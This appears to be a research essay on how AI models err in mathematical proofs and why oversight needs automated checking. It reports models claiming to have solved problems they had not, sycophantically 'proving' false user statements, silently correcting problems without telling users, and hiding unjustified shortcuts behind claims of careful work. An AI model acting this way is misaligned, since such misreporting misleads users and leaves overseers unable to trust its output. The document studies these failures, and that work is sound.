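Kong and colleagues compared the failures of two solvers on ProverBench, their test of university proofs. GPT-5.5-xhigh scored highest on the test, and Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller open model, scored among the lowest.

| Type of error | Intern-S2-Preview-35B | GPT-5.5-xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 48 (27.1%) | 41 (43.6%) |
| Assumption | 17 (9.6%) | 12 (12.8%) |
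| Reasoning | 81 (45.8%) | 26 (27.7%) |
| Structure | 18 (10.2%) | 2 (2.1%) |
| Other | 13 (7.3%) | 13 (13.8%) |
| All failed proofs | 177 | 94 |

In a strategy error, the solver misreads the problem or tries to prove the wrong thing. Assumption errors are unsupported premises and misapplied theorems. Reasoning errors include logical leaps, circular arguments, false facts and miscalculations. Structural errors are incomplete arguments and references to the wrong earlier step.

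GPT-5.5-xhigh made slightly fewer strategy errors than the weaker model, 41 against 48, and far fewer reasoning errors, 26 against 81. Strategy errors make up a larger share of its mistakes mostly because its other errors are rarer. Calculation slips fell from 11 to 1 and unjustified leaps from 41 to 13, but misreadings of the problem rose from 12 to 14.

Of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 41 strategy errors, 27 were what Kong and colleagues call wrong proof intent, in which the solver misjudges whether the statement is true or which direction to prove. In one example, a model declared a true proposition false and tried to construct a counterexample. A true proposition has no counterexample, so any attempt that claims to have found one must also contain a false step. Whether such an attempt counts as a strategy error or a reasoning error therefore depends on whether the person classifying it looks at the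 mistaken aim or the false step, and another team might have produced a different table from the same proofs.

The table also counts some sound proofs as failures. The paper's own checker labeled the proofs, and if its measured accuracy holds here, more than a quarter of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 94 recorded failures were sound. The paper doesn't say who assigned the error types. The table covers only two solvers, so the broad contrast is more reliable than the exact shares.

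### Errors carried forward

A solver builds on its own earlier lines, so one mistake can make much of what follows wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe a solver that computes x = 2 when x should be 3, then applies correct algebra to the wrong value. In a statistics problem from Kong and colleagues, a solver used the wrong row to compute one probability, and so got an expected value, a covariance and a correlation coefficient wrong.

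Many of the first errors in ProcessBench come early, in steps 0 to 3 for the GSM8K and MATH problems and steps 1 to 5 for the two olympiad sets. A flawed solution therefore often has several further steps that rest on the mistake. These positions don't show that solvers are especially bad at opening steps. Flawed MATH solutions average 6.8 steps, so steps 0 to 3 are more than half of a typical one. First errors would also tend to come early if every step were equally risky, because the first error can only be in step 6 if the six steps before it are sound.

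A model can make an error even when it has the knowledge to avoid it. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on proofs in a bare logical notation that a program can check. The models often wrote proofs containing invalid inferences that they could reject when shown them in isolation. This evidence comes from abstract logic rather than ordinary mathematics, but it suggests that some errors depend on the surrounding proof and that rechecking a single step on its own could catch them.

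### Pressure to produce an answer

Human olympiad contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, and their most common failure is finding no solution. The models in *Proof or Bluff?* almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The exceptions were two attempts at one problem, in which the model wrote that it couldn't give a rigorous solution.

Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible for the invented facts. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, and the reward often depends only on whether the final answer is correct. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess that is right 20 percent of the time earns 0.2 on average, while an honest "I could not solve this" earns nothing. Such training favours guessing and never penalises a bad argument for the guess. This explanation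 is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by training models in different ways.

Unverified proposals may have a different cause. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 show their working before they answer, and these drafts suggest that the models had trouble selecting which calculations and statements to include in the solution. The solution then has "it is easy to show that" where the argument should be. If this explanation is right, some of the gaps arise when the model writes up its solution, and it may have had a better argument than the one it presented.

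Telling models to be candid doesn't remove the problem. ProverBench tells solvers to say clearly when they are unsure of a step, because that is much better than making a false claim. Even so, only one of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 94 failures was classed as an incomplete argument and 13 as "other", so few could have been proofs that openly stopped short.

### Accepting a false premise

A user can also introduce the error by asking for a proof of something false. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model goes along with a user's mistaken claim. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) measured it with 504 problems from 2025 contests. GPT-5-mini used the official solutions to turn each problem into a plausible but false statement, and an IMO medallist reviewed and refined the results. One original problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version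 asks for a proof that it has none.

GPT-5 "proved" the false statement in 29.0 percent of cases, the lowest rate of the ten models. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, at 70.2 percent. Another model did the marking, and it agreed with human labels 95 percent of the time on a sample of 250 responses. On the proof problems alone, GPT-5's rate was 38.9 percent. It was 21.5 percent where GPT-5 could prove the original theorem and 47.7 percent where it couldn't, so difficulty matters a lot. It isn't the whole story, though, since GPT-5 still accepted about a fifth of the false statements whose true versions it could prove. (A small automatic checker decided which originals it had proved, so the split is approximate.)

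Models were even more likely to "prove" a false statement when they appeared to have written it themselves. Petrov and colleagues asked a model to invent a theorem, replaced its reply with a false statement from the test, and then asked it to prove "its own" theorem. The rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 points. This fits the idea that solvers treat their earlier text as correct, although here the researchers had planted the error.

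Telling the models to check the problem before attempting it helped some of them considerably. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by 34.1 points, mostly because it proved the correct version instead, often without telling the user that the original was false. A user who didn't read closely might end up believing the false statement. Further training on good responses helped less, lowering the rate of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 55.6 to 51.0 percent. Any such remedy could make a model too suspicious of true statements, which caused some of GPT-5.5-xhigh's strategy errors. The training doesn't seem to have had this effect on Qwen3-4B, since it solved slightly more of the original problems afterward.

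GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the more capable models in the test tended to do better, so current models may well have lower rates. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes another test with false statements that MathArena has built since. A model gets no points if it treats the statement as true, one if it neither goes along fully nor says that the statement is false, and two if it says that the statement is false or had to be changed. A silent correction therefore no longer earns full credit.

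### Does reliability fall with length?

If small errors can occur anywhere, long proofs should be in trouble. Suppose that a proof has 50 steps, that each is right with probability 0.98, and that the steps are independent. The chance that all of them are right is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or 36 percent. At 99 percent reliability per step it rises to about 61 percent, and a 90 percent chance of a flawless proof requires steps that are right about 99.8 percent of the time.

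The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors in different steps are independent. A reliability of 98 percent per step means one wrong step per 50-step proof on average, which is compatible with any share of flawless proofs from 0 to 98 percent. The share is 0 if every proof has exactly one wrong step, and 98 percent if all the wrong steps are in 2 percent of the proofs, which are wrong from start to finish.

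Carried-forward errors push the result towards the better end of that range. If each initial mistake makes ten steps wrong, an average of one wrong step per proof means that only one proof in ten is flawed. Differences in difficulty between proofs have a similar effect. Suppose that steps are 99.9 percent reliable in half of the proofs and 96.1 percent reliable in the other half. The average is still 98 percent, but about 54 percent of the proofs are flawless, rather than 36 percent.

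Solvers also go back and repair their work, which the calculation doesn't account for. If a solver makes an error in 2 percent of steps but finds and fixes half of those errors, its effective reliability is 99 percent per step, and the chance of a flawless proof is 61 percent. If it fixes nine in ten, the chance is about 90 percent. It's hard to say which figure is realistic. In BrokenMath, having the model repeatedly check and revise its answer lowered the rate of false proofs by 12.5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, to 43.1 percent, and by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen3-235B. Many false proofs remained, and these results concern whole answers to false problems rather than slips within a sound approach.

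Repairs aren't independent of the original errors either. A solver that misunderstands a theorem may misunderstand it again when rereading the proof, so the surviving errors are likely to be those it is worst at detecting. When Petrov and colleagues had the Qwen models choose the best of four of their own answers, the models often preferred a false proof to an answer that identified the problem.

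Finally, a proof with a wrong step can sometimes be repaired. Kong and colleagues had their annotators separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones, which a minor correction can fix. The circle proof had one of each. In step 5 the solver mixed up two sign conventions, which is easy to fix, and in step 9 it made the fatal error of assuming without proof that a shortest curve exists. The 36 percent is the chance that every step is right, so a proof counts as a failure even if its only errors are recoverable, like the one in step 5.

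## Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by a faulty method. Crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the right answer is 1/2. A final-answer check accepts the first solution and rejects the second, although both use the same faulty method.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways in which a model can reach a right answer by faulty reasoning. Four people examined solutions by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, after training that rewarded only final answers. The most common fault, with 34 cases, was an unchecked operation that might not be allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero, on a problem where this happened to do no harm. Another 22 cases were numerical coincidences, such as cancelling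 the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 cases, which the paper calls Miracle Steps, the solution went through some disconnected steps and then stated the correct value. The model also generalised from a few examples (21 cases), made convenient assumptions that happened to be true (18), and made errors that were irrelevant to the question (15), such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the problem asks for |x|. Errors of this last kind matter much less than Miracle Steps, which leave the answer with no support.

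### How often it happens

The best-known figures come from ProcessBench, for which Zheng and colleagues had experts look for the first error in each solution, whether its final answer was right or wrong. The table covers only the solutions with right final answers.

| Problem set | Solutions with a right final answer | Number with a process error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
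| MATH (competition) | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

For Omni-MATH, the experts found no error in 241 of the 500 solutions, so the share with an error is

(500 − 241) / 500 = 51.8 percent.

On the hardest set, slightly more than half of the solutions with correct answers were flawed. This share rose with difficulty for every solver, and none did much worse than the rest.

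These rates describe open models from 2024 or earlier. Zheng and colleagues chose the solutions so that neither the weakest nor the strongest models would dominate, and the rates therefore don't describe any single model. They also discarded the roughly 30 percent of cases on which the experts couldn't agree. This probably made the rates too low, because it is harder for experts to agree on where the first error is than to agree that there is no error. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed on 80.1 percent of the sound ones but only 47.8 percent of the flawed ones.

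Uesato and colleagues measured the same thing in 2022 by having people check 200 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers from each solver. At least 12.4 percent of these solutions contained a major mistake when the solver had seen only five worked examples and otherwise learned from final answers, compared with 3.8 percent when it had learned from human judgements of individual steps. Both figures are rough. The 12.4 percent is an average over raters, and it falls to 2.1 percent if two raters must both see a mistake and rises to 22.8 percent if one is enough.

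Models with similar scores on final answers can differ in how often their reasoning is valid. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) took 112 contest problems with a final answer, kept only solutions that reached the correct one, and had former olympiad contestants judge whether each solution was a valid proof. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8 percent and that of o3, an OpenAI model, by almost 30 percent, although the two had similar scores on final answers. A valid proof accompanied 59.5 percent of o3's answers, but the paper's wording leaves it unclear whether this is a share of all its answers or only the correct ones, so between a third and two fifths of its correct answers lacked a valid proof.

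When two judges marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4 percent of the time. From this, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that a single judge errs about 5 percent of the time. Errors at that rate can't explain o3's result, but they could explain a good part of Gemini's.

Newer models seem to do better, though the evidence is less direct. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16 percent) contained a false step. Most of these errors did not harm the argument. Eight were in reasoning that the model repaired or abandoned, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors too small or too remote to change the answer.

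The supporting argument itself failed in only two of the 154. One question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The solver argued that the frequency goes down because of a drop in amplitude, which is a different quantity. The frequency does go down, but the cause is the mute's added mass.

These figures don't show that faulty reasoning has nearly disappeared since ProcessBench, because Yeadon and colleagues counted only false claims, while the ProcessBench experts also counted missing justifications. Short-answer physics questions are also a different kind of task from olympiad problems. Some of the labels are uncertain too. Physicists annotated about three quarters of the solutions, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 critical cases.

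*Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of language models to examine solutions by nemotron-3-super to problems from that year's AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number. The panel flagged an average of 0.99 defects per solution with a right answer, 0.17 of them fatal, and 4.86 per solution with a wrong answer, 2.31 of them fatal. So at most 17 percent of the right-answer solutions were flagged for a fatal defect, and fewer if some had several. Some of the flagged defects may be false alarms.

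Right answers can rest on flawed reasoning much more often when a problem invites shortcuts. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning, and gave them to leading models from 2025. GPT-5 had flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. This shows that stronger models can take the same shortcuts, but these rates can't be used as estimates for ordinary problems because of how the questions were selected.

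### Shortcuts that the solution conceals

A flawed solution is harder to catch if it claims to contain work that isn't there. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such cases in answers to 215 Putnam problems, leaving out problems whose answers are easy to guess. One asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation

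2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. The answer is n = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its extended reasoning switched off, tried a single pair of values for n = 2, saw that it didn't work, and announced that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2.

A proof has to rule out infinitely many combinations. For n ≥ 3, one can show that a, b and c must all be even. Halving them gives a smaller solution whose numbers must also be even, so the halving could continue forever, which is impossible for positive whole numbers. For n = 2, the same argument works with divisibility by 3. Claude's solution contains no such argument. When the researchers showed the model the step in a separate conversation, it labeled the deduction invalid.

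Arcuschin and colleagues tested a reasoning model and an ordinary model from each of three developers. They counted a right answer as having an unfaithful shortcut if the solution relied on a clearly illogical step without acknowledging it. A model flagged the candidates, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. Reasoning models took such shortcuts, but less often than ordinary ones in all three pairs, with a gap of about 17 percentage points. The researchers treat the rates as lower bounds. Shortcuts seem more likely on some problems than others. When the models tried the affected problems again, 65 percent of the new attempts contained a shortcut, compared with 18.8 percent overall.

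Some of these jumps may occur because the model recalls the answer. Mang and colleagues asked their small model for answers without any working and looked at its 64 likeliest candidates. The right answer was among them for 83 percent of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63 percent of those with other faults. They suspect that the model had memorised some answers before its final training and could jump to them when a derivation failed. Because 64 is a large number of candidates, the result suggests that the model could produce the answer without working, but not that it simply knew it.

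### Why the reward treats both alike

In the usual form of final-answer training, the solver attempts each problem several times, and a program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely.

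Suppose a solver makes eight attempts. Three are sound and give the right answer, two are flawed but give the right answer, and three are flawed and give a wrong one. The average reward is 5/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so every right answer has an advantage of about +0.77 and every wrong one about −1.29. The two flawed solutions with right answers are reinforced exactly as much as the three sound ones, because the formula does not depend on the steps.

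If training eliminates the wrong answers and increases the share of the other solutions proportionally, the solver's answers will always be correct, but two fifths of its solutions will still contain flawed reasoning. Every attempt will then receive the average reward of 1, so the reward will no longer change the solver.

Faulty reasoning is more likely to be rewarded in training when the answer is easy to guess. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) analyses multiple-choice problems, where a random guess among four options earns the reward a quarter of the time, whatever the reasoning. Adding options or making the wrong ones more tempting reduces these accidental rewards, but can't remove them if the model has a shortcut that reliably finds the right option.

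### Whether such training improves reasoning anyway

Final-answer training has nonetheless worked very well. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls it the standard way to develop strong reasoning and credits it with bringing open models to expert level. A solver probably could not improve that much without reasoning better.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give an argument for why the reasoning should improve too. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound attempt gets the right answer, β the chance that a flawed attempt does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With enough attempts, the average advantages are

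- sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- flawed reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

When training rewards only the final answer, sound reasoning gains on average and flawed reasoning loses, provided that sound reasoning is more likely to reach the correct answer (α > β). Suppose three of eight solutions are soundly reasoned (p = 3/8) and all three are correct (α = 1), while two of the five flawed solutions are correct by luck (β = 2/5). If each reward is normalized by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the average is about +0.77 for sound reasoning and −0.46 for flawed reasoning. The two lucky solutions still gain, but the three wrong ones pull the average for flawed reasoning below zero.

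The assumption that α exceeds β is reasonable, since a complete and valid argument should almost always lead to the right answer. But the result is about flawed reasoning as a whole, so a particular kind of flawed reasoning can still become more common if it usually produces right answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training may reinforce such reasoning. The argument also doesn't show that right answers will become more trustworthy. In the example, sound reasoning grows from three eighths of all attempts to three fifths only because the wrong answers disappear, while its share among right answers stays at three fifths throughout.

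Wen and colleagues measured the share of correct answers that were reached by sound reasoning while training the open model Qwen2.5-32B. This share rose steadily from the start on both easy and hard training problems, which is more than their theorem guarantees. After 180 rounds of training, the model nearly always got the easy problems right, but a substantial fraction of those solutions still had flawed reasoning. A model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning, reading each solution several times. The researchers checked only some of its verdicts by hand, so the upward trend is more convincing than any exact level.

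They also compared the original model with a trained version on AIME problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each. The original model caught up when it needed only one right answer among its attempts, but it remained well behind when the reasoning also had to be sound. Guessing may explain part of the difference. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. The advantage of training was less clear on two easier problem sets and absent on a set with many physics problems.

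Arcuschin and colleagues also found that their reasoning models, which had received this type of training, took fewer hidden shortcuts than the ordinary models. The two groups differ in other ways, so the training may not be the only cause. Arcuschin and colleagues still expect future models to take such shortcuts unless training methods change, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the steps are correct.

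An older experiment by Uesato and colleagues, which used human raters, is less encouraging. They took a solver that had learned from human-written solutions and trained it further on final answers. Wrong answers fell from 22.3 to 20.2 percent, but the share of correct-answer solutions with reasoning mistakes went from 11.4 to 12.1 percent, a difference within the noise. When a reward model chose among the solutions, that share was only 4.4 percent for the original solver and 3.7 percent for the further-trained one. A solver trained on final answers can therefore reason fairly soundly, but most of the improvement here came from choosing better solutions.

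Other results suggest that the effect depends on the problem. Samineni and Kalwar (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, found that training made reasoning steps more coherent, especially on problems that the model could solve only after training. They distinguish coherence from validity, because steps can fit together locally without forming a sound argument. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies a group of problems on which reasoning quality, as scored by GPT-5-mini, did not improve in solutions that reached the right answer.

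*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether the written reasoning affects the answer and is enough to support it. Final-answer training generally improved neither, except on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Those tasks go beyond mathematics, and reasoning can be valid without having influenced the answer, so this is only indirect evidence about process errors. Together, the studies make it likely that final-answer training reduces faulty reasoning where the solver learns a method that really works, but they give little reason to expect more of the same training to remove the remaining faults.

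### When the checker knows the answer

A checker can look for faulty reasoning by reading the steps, but knowing the answer can mislead the checker too. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models check the physics solutions, first without the reference answer and then with it. They told the models that the reference answer was correct, but warned them that a right answer doesn't imply sound reasoning. With the reference answer, the models flagged about 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. Among the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the share flagged fell by about 8 points, which could be due to chance.

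An overall score can hide this weakness. When given the correct answer, the models averaged 79.6 percent on balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's accuracy on sound solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 88.8 percent without detecting any of the 24 flawed solutions that reached correct answers.

The researchers then told seven of the models that each solution's wrong answer was correct. The models flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a model working without an answer had located the first error exactly. Given the false answer, it accepted the solution in 98 of those cases.

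This could happen without deliberate deception, because answer keys contain mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions, and 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. They recommend that tests of checkers include a condition where the checker isn't given the answer, and that results be reported separately for flawed solutions with correct final answers.

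## Why oversight is said to need automated error detection

An answer key covers only the last line of a solution, so the obvious way to find a faulty step is to have a competent person read the whole thing. Many researchers doubt that people can supervise capable models this way. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Capable models still make mistakes.
2. A right answer or convincing prose can hide a mistake.
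3. People can't check enough of the work, or can't check it well enough.
4. Unnoticed mistakes do damage, both in training and when people use the results.
5. Therefore programs have to do part of the checking.

In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues argue that models should be able to find errors automatically, because models regularly make mistakes in mathematics and supervision will have to extend to tasks that most people find difficult. They also see errors in solutions that reach the right answer as a sign of the limits of training that rewards only final answers.

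In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, says that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly and emphasising the wrong things, but that a model's arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by 16 researchers that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, warns that such arguments put reviewers under growing pressure. In The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* (2026), Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, says that wrong drafts are easy to produce and that, once they enter the literature, other people build new results on them.

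Lightman and colleagues make a related argument about training. They say that rewarding a solver's steps is safer than rewarding only its answer, and makes its reasoning easier to follow. Rewarding steps encourages reasoning that people endorse, whereas rewarding only the answer can teach the solver methods that its developers would reject. In their experiments, a reward model trained on judgements of steps also picked out right answers more often than one trained on final answers.

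But people sometimes endorse invalid reasoning. If labellers accept a plausible false step, training rewards it, and the solver learns to write more like it. There are also far too many solutions for people to label. A training run with 10,000 problems and eight attempts at each would produce 80,000 solutions. At the Hard2Verify experts' pace of about two and a half hours per solution, reading them all once would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 100 people. School problems would go faster, but developers would still need a program to do most of the judging. Lightman and colleagues trained one on their human labels.

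### How well people can check

The solutions in ProcessBench averaged only five to nine steps, but the experts labeling them hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. This slowed them down and made their labels worse, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions. The table shows how many experts it then took before three agreed.

| Problem set | Sound solutions: first three agreed | Flawed solutions: first three agreed | Flawed solutions: five experts needed |
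|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.9% | 66.7% | 12.1% |
| MATH | 91.9% | 59.4% | 16.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0% | 52.8% | 23.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 80.1% | 47.8% | 26.6% |

Agreement fell as the problems got harder, and it was always much lower for flawed solutions. The percentages exclude the roughly 30 percent of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded. If they discarded flawed Omni-MATH solutions at that rate, the first three experts agreed on only about a third of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they read.

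This doesn't mean that a typical expert was wrong most of the time. Suppose that each expert independently finds the correct first error with probability q, and that wrong verdicts never coincide. The chances that the third matching verdict comes from the third, fourth or fifth expert are

q³, 3q³(1 − q) and 6q³(1 − q)².

For q = 0.75, these are about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.16. The first three experts then agree on 47 percent of the solutions that survive, which is very close to the Omni-MATH figure, so experts who are right three times in four could have produced that figure. But the same model predicts that only 10 percent of solutions would be discarded, and the real rate was three times as high. This suggests that some solutions were much harder to judge than others, or that the experts had different ideas of what counts as an error.

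In these figures, two experts also count as disagreeing when they both reject a solution but place the error in different steps. The experts sometimes agreed that a solution was correct when its final answer contradicted the answer key, which is a more direct sign that they missed errors. This happened in fewer than 1 percent of cases, mostly on olympiad-level problems, and the key may have been wrong in some of them.

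ProcessBench therefore moderately supports the premise about people. Experts can check short solutions fairly well, but the hard ones need more than one reader, and even five may not be enough. Someone who checks new research has no reference solution and much more to read. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), many of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October run to over 100 pages. Infobae (2026) reports that only one of the thirty that Kevin Buzzard went through had a formal proof, and that he expects the community to take time to accept the results.

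Monash University mathematician Melissa Lee writes in an article republished by the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2026) that reviewing a long technical paper can take years. ChatGPT Pro needed far less time to write one. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average at about three hours of ordinary computing per result, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000.

Mathematicians have had to ask what to do with proofs that nobody understands. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without pay. OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, and they decided to set up an independent group instead. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 survey replies, starts from the norm that authors understand their paper, have checked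 it and take responsibility for it. Someone who prompts a model for a proof may be unable to do any of these things.

AGMAI recommends that papers with a human author who understands them go through ordinary peer review. If a paper has no such author, AGMAI wants the laboratory to rewrite the proof in the normal style of a mathematical paper, formalise it as far as possible and state clearly how much of it is formalised. The laboratory should also help pay for the work of understanding the proof, but mathematicians should direct that work. AGMAI would prefer laboratories not to test advanced problems on proprietary models at all.

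OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice for the October release. Peter Woit of Columbia University, who writes a blog about fundamental physics, claims in *Slopocalypse* that OpenAI ignored the recommendations completely. AGMAI left it to the mathematical community to judge how well OpenAI had followed them.

### The Yang–Mills review

The review of OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof shows how people review a proof that is too long for them to check. According to the announcement quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), OpenAI's model produced a prose proof on 9 September, and the company finished the formal version on 16 October. Five physicists then examined the material, and on 3 November they reported that they were comparing the definitions and statements in the formal proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the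 existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

A week later they said they were satisfied and published the formal proof, which has about a million lines of code. They held back the 1,147 pages of prose, which they did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They could still accept the result because a computer had checked every inference. They themselves had to decide whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced.

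Douglas and colleagues reported on 25 November that the formal theorem was initially slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it built on. A program that checks inferences would not have caught either fault, since a weak theorem can have a valid proof.

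The same statement ended the secrecy. The committee still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful, so that a proof can appear together with an account of what it establishes. But it accepts that physicists as a whole should decide on such a policy, and until they do, it will not delay any material. It released everything that remained, including the 1,147 pages, and marked each item as not yet assessed by the committee. AGMAI had called for immediate release a month earlier.

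The review is finished for the first submission but not for the rest, which includes claims about two further theories. Woit (2026), in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, calls the committee's first assessments of those claims highly incomplete. He also disputes the main result in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He points out that the official statement of the prize problem excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless its author also establishes certain properties of the theory, and he argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. The committee tested whether the theory is Yang–Mills theory, so its tests don't obviously answer his objection. Both sides accept that the formal proof is valid but disagree about what it proves, and that question still needs people who know the subject.

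### Why not just check the answers?

Someone who only needs the value of an integral may not care how the solver found it. Comparing answers is easy, and training on final answers has produced strong solvers. The objection is a good one for this kind of use if someone has a reliable answer key.

Open problems have no key, but some of their solutions are still easy to check. Euler conjectured that a fifth power is never the sum of fewer than five positive fifth powers. The equation

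27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

refutes him, and anyone with a computer can confirm it without knowing how its discoverers found it. If most results were like this, there would be little need to read proofs. But by the count of Leech and colleagues, only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21 percent, are counterexamples, and a counterexample can itself need a long proof that it has the required property. Most of the others are general proofs, where the argument is the only evidence for the claim.

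### Is checking easier than solving?

The case for automated checking often relies on the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 takes a few seconds, but finding those two factors of 8,633 by hand takes much longer. The P versus NP problem is, roughly, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think it can't, but nobody has proved this.

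Formal proofs are easier to check than to find, because a program can go through them one inference at a time. Ordinary proofs have less of this advantage, because they leave out steps the reader must fill in, and each gap is a small problem in its own right. The ProcessBench experts hesitated when they didn't know how to solve the problem, which suggests that checking drew on much the same knowledge as solving. Accepting a proof also takes more work than rejecting one, because a reader can reject it after finding a single fatal error but has to confirm that every step holds before accepting it.

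Checking can still be much quicker. Andrew Wiles worked for seven years on Fermat's last theorem before he presented a proof in 1993. A reviewer found a serious flaw during peer review, and Wiles then needed another year to repair it, as Live Science recounts. The reviewer didn't have to invent the proof or know how to mend it. (Wiles was also writing for specialists who shared his background, which isn't true of a model's 1,147 pages.)

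People may spend years checking the October manuscripts, which a model wrote in hours. This shows that human checking is slow, which is a reason to automate it. It compares a human checker with a machine solver, but the relevant comparison for an automated checker is between two machines. Older evidence on that comparison was mixed. Zheng and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2023) and Kamoi and colleagues (2024), who argue that general models struggle to find and correct their own reasoning errors without outside feedback. They also cite Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), who trained models to write useful critiques and found that more capable models did this better. Current models are much stronger than the models in those studies, so their measured reliability is a better guide.

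A checker that is no better at mathematics than the solver can still help if it makes different mistakes, so the argument doesn't depend on checking being easier than solving. The checker helps much less if it and the solver misunderstand the same theorem.

### False confidence

An unreliable checker could make oversight worse. Suppose that 20 of 100 proofs are flawed and that a careful reader would catch 15 of them and miss 5. A checker that catches only 12 and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 sound proofs would accept 80 proofs, 8 of them flawed.

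If people read the accepted proofs as carefully as before, they should catch about 6 of those 8 and miss about 2, assuming the proofs that fool the checker are no harder for people to judge. If people stop reading because the checker approved the proofs, all 8 get through, which is worse than having no checker. The checker can therefore reduce or increase the number of missed errors, depending on how people use its verdicts.

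There is already some evidence that approval can cover less than it seems to. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution, another claim about a prize problem, with a formal proof. According to the Hindustan Times, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the formal proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the formal proof does solve the problem, so the result probably stands, but the formal proof doesn't guarantee the paper's argument. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that 42 percent of the results in the larger release had a complete formal proof, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

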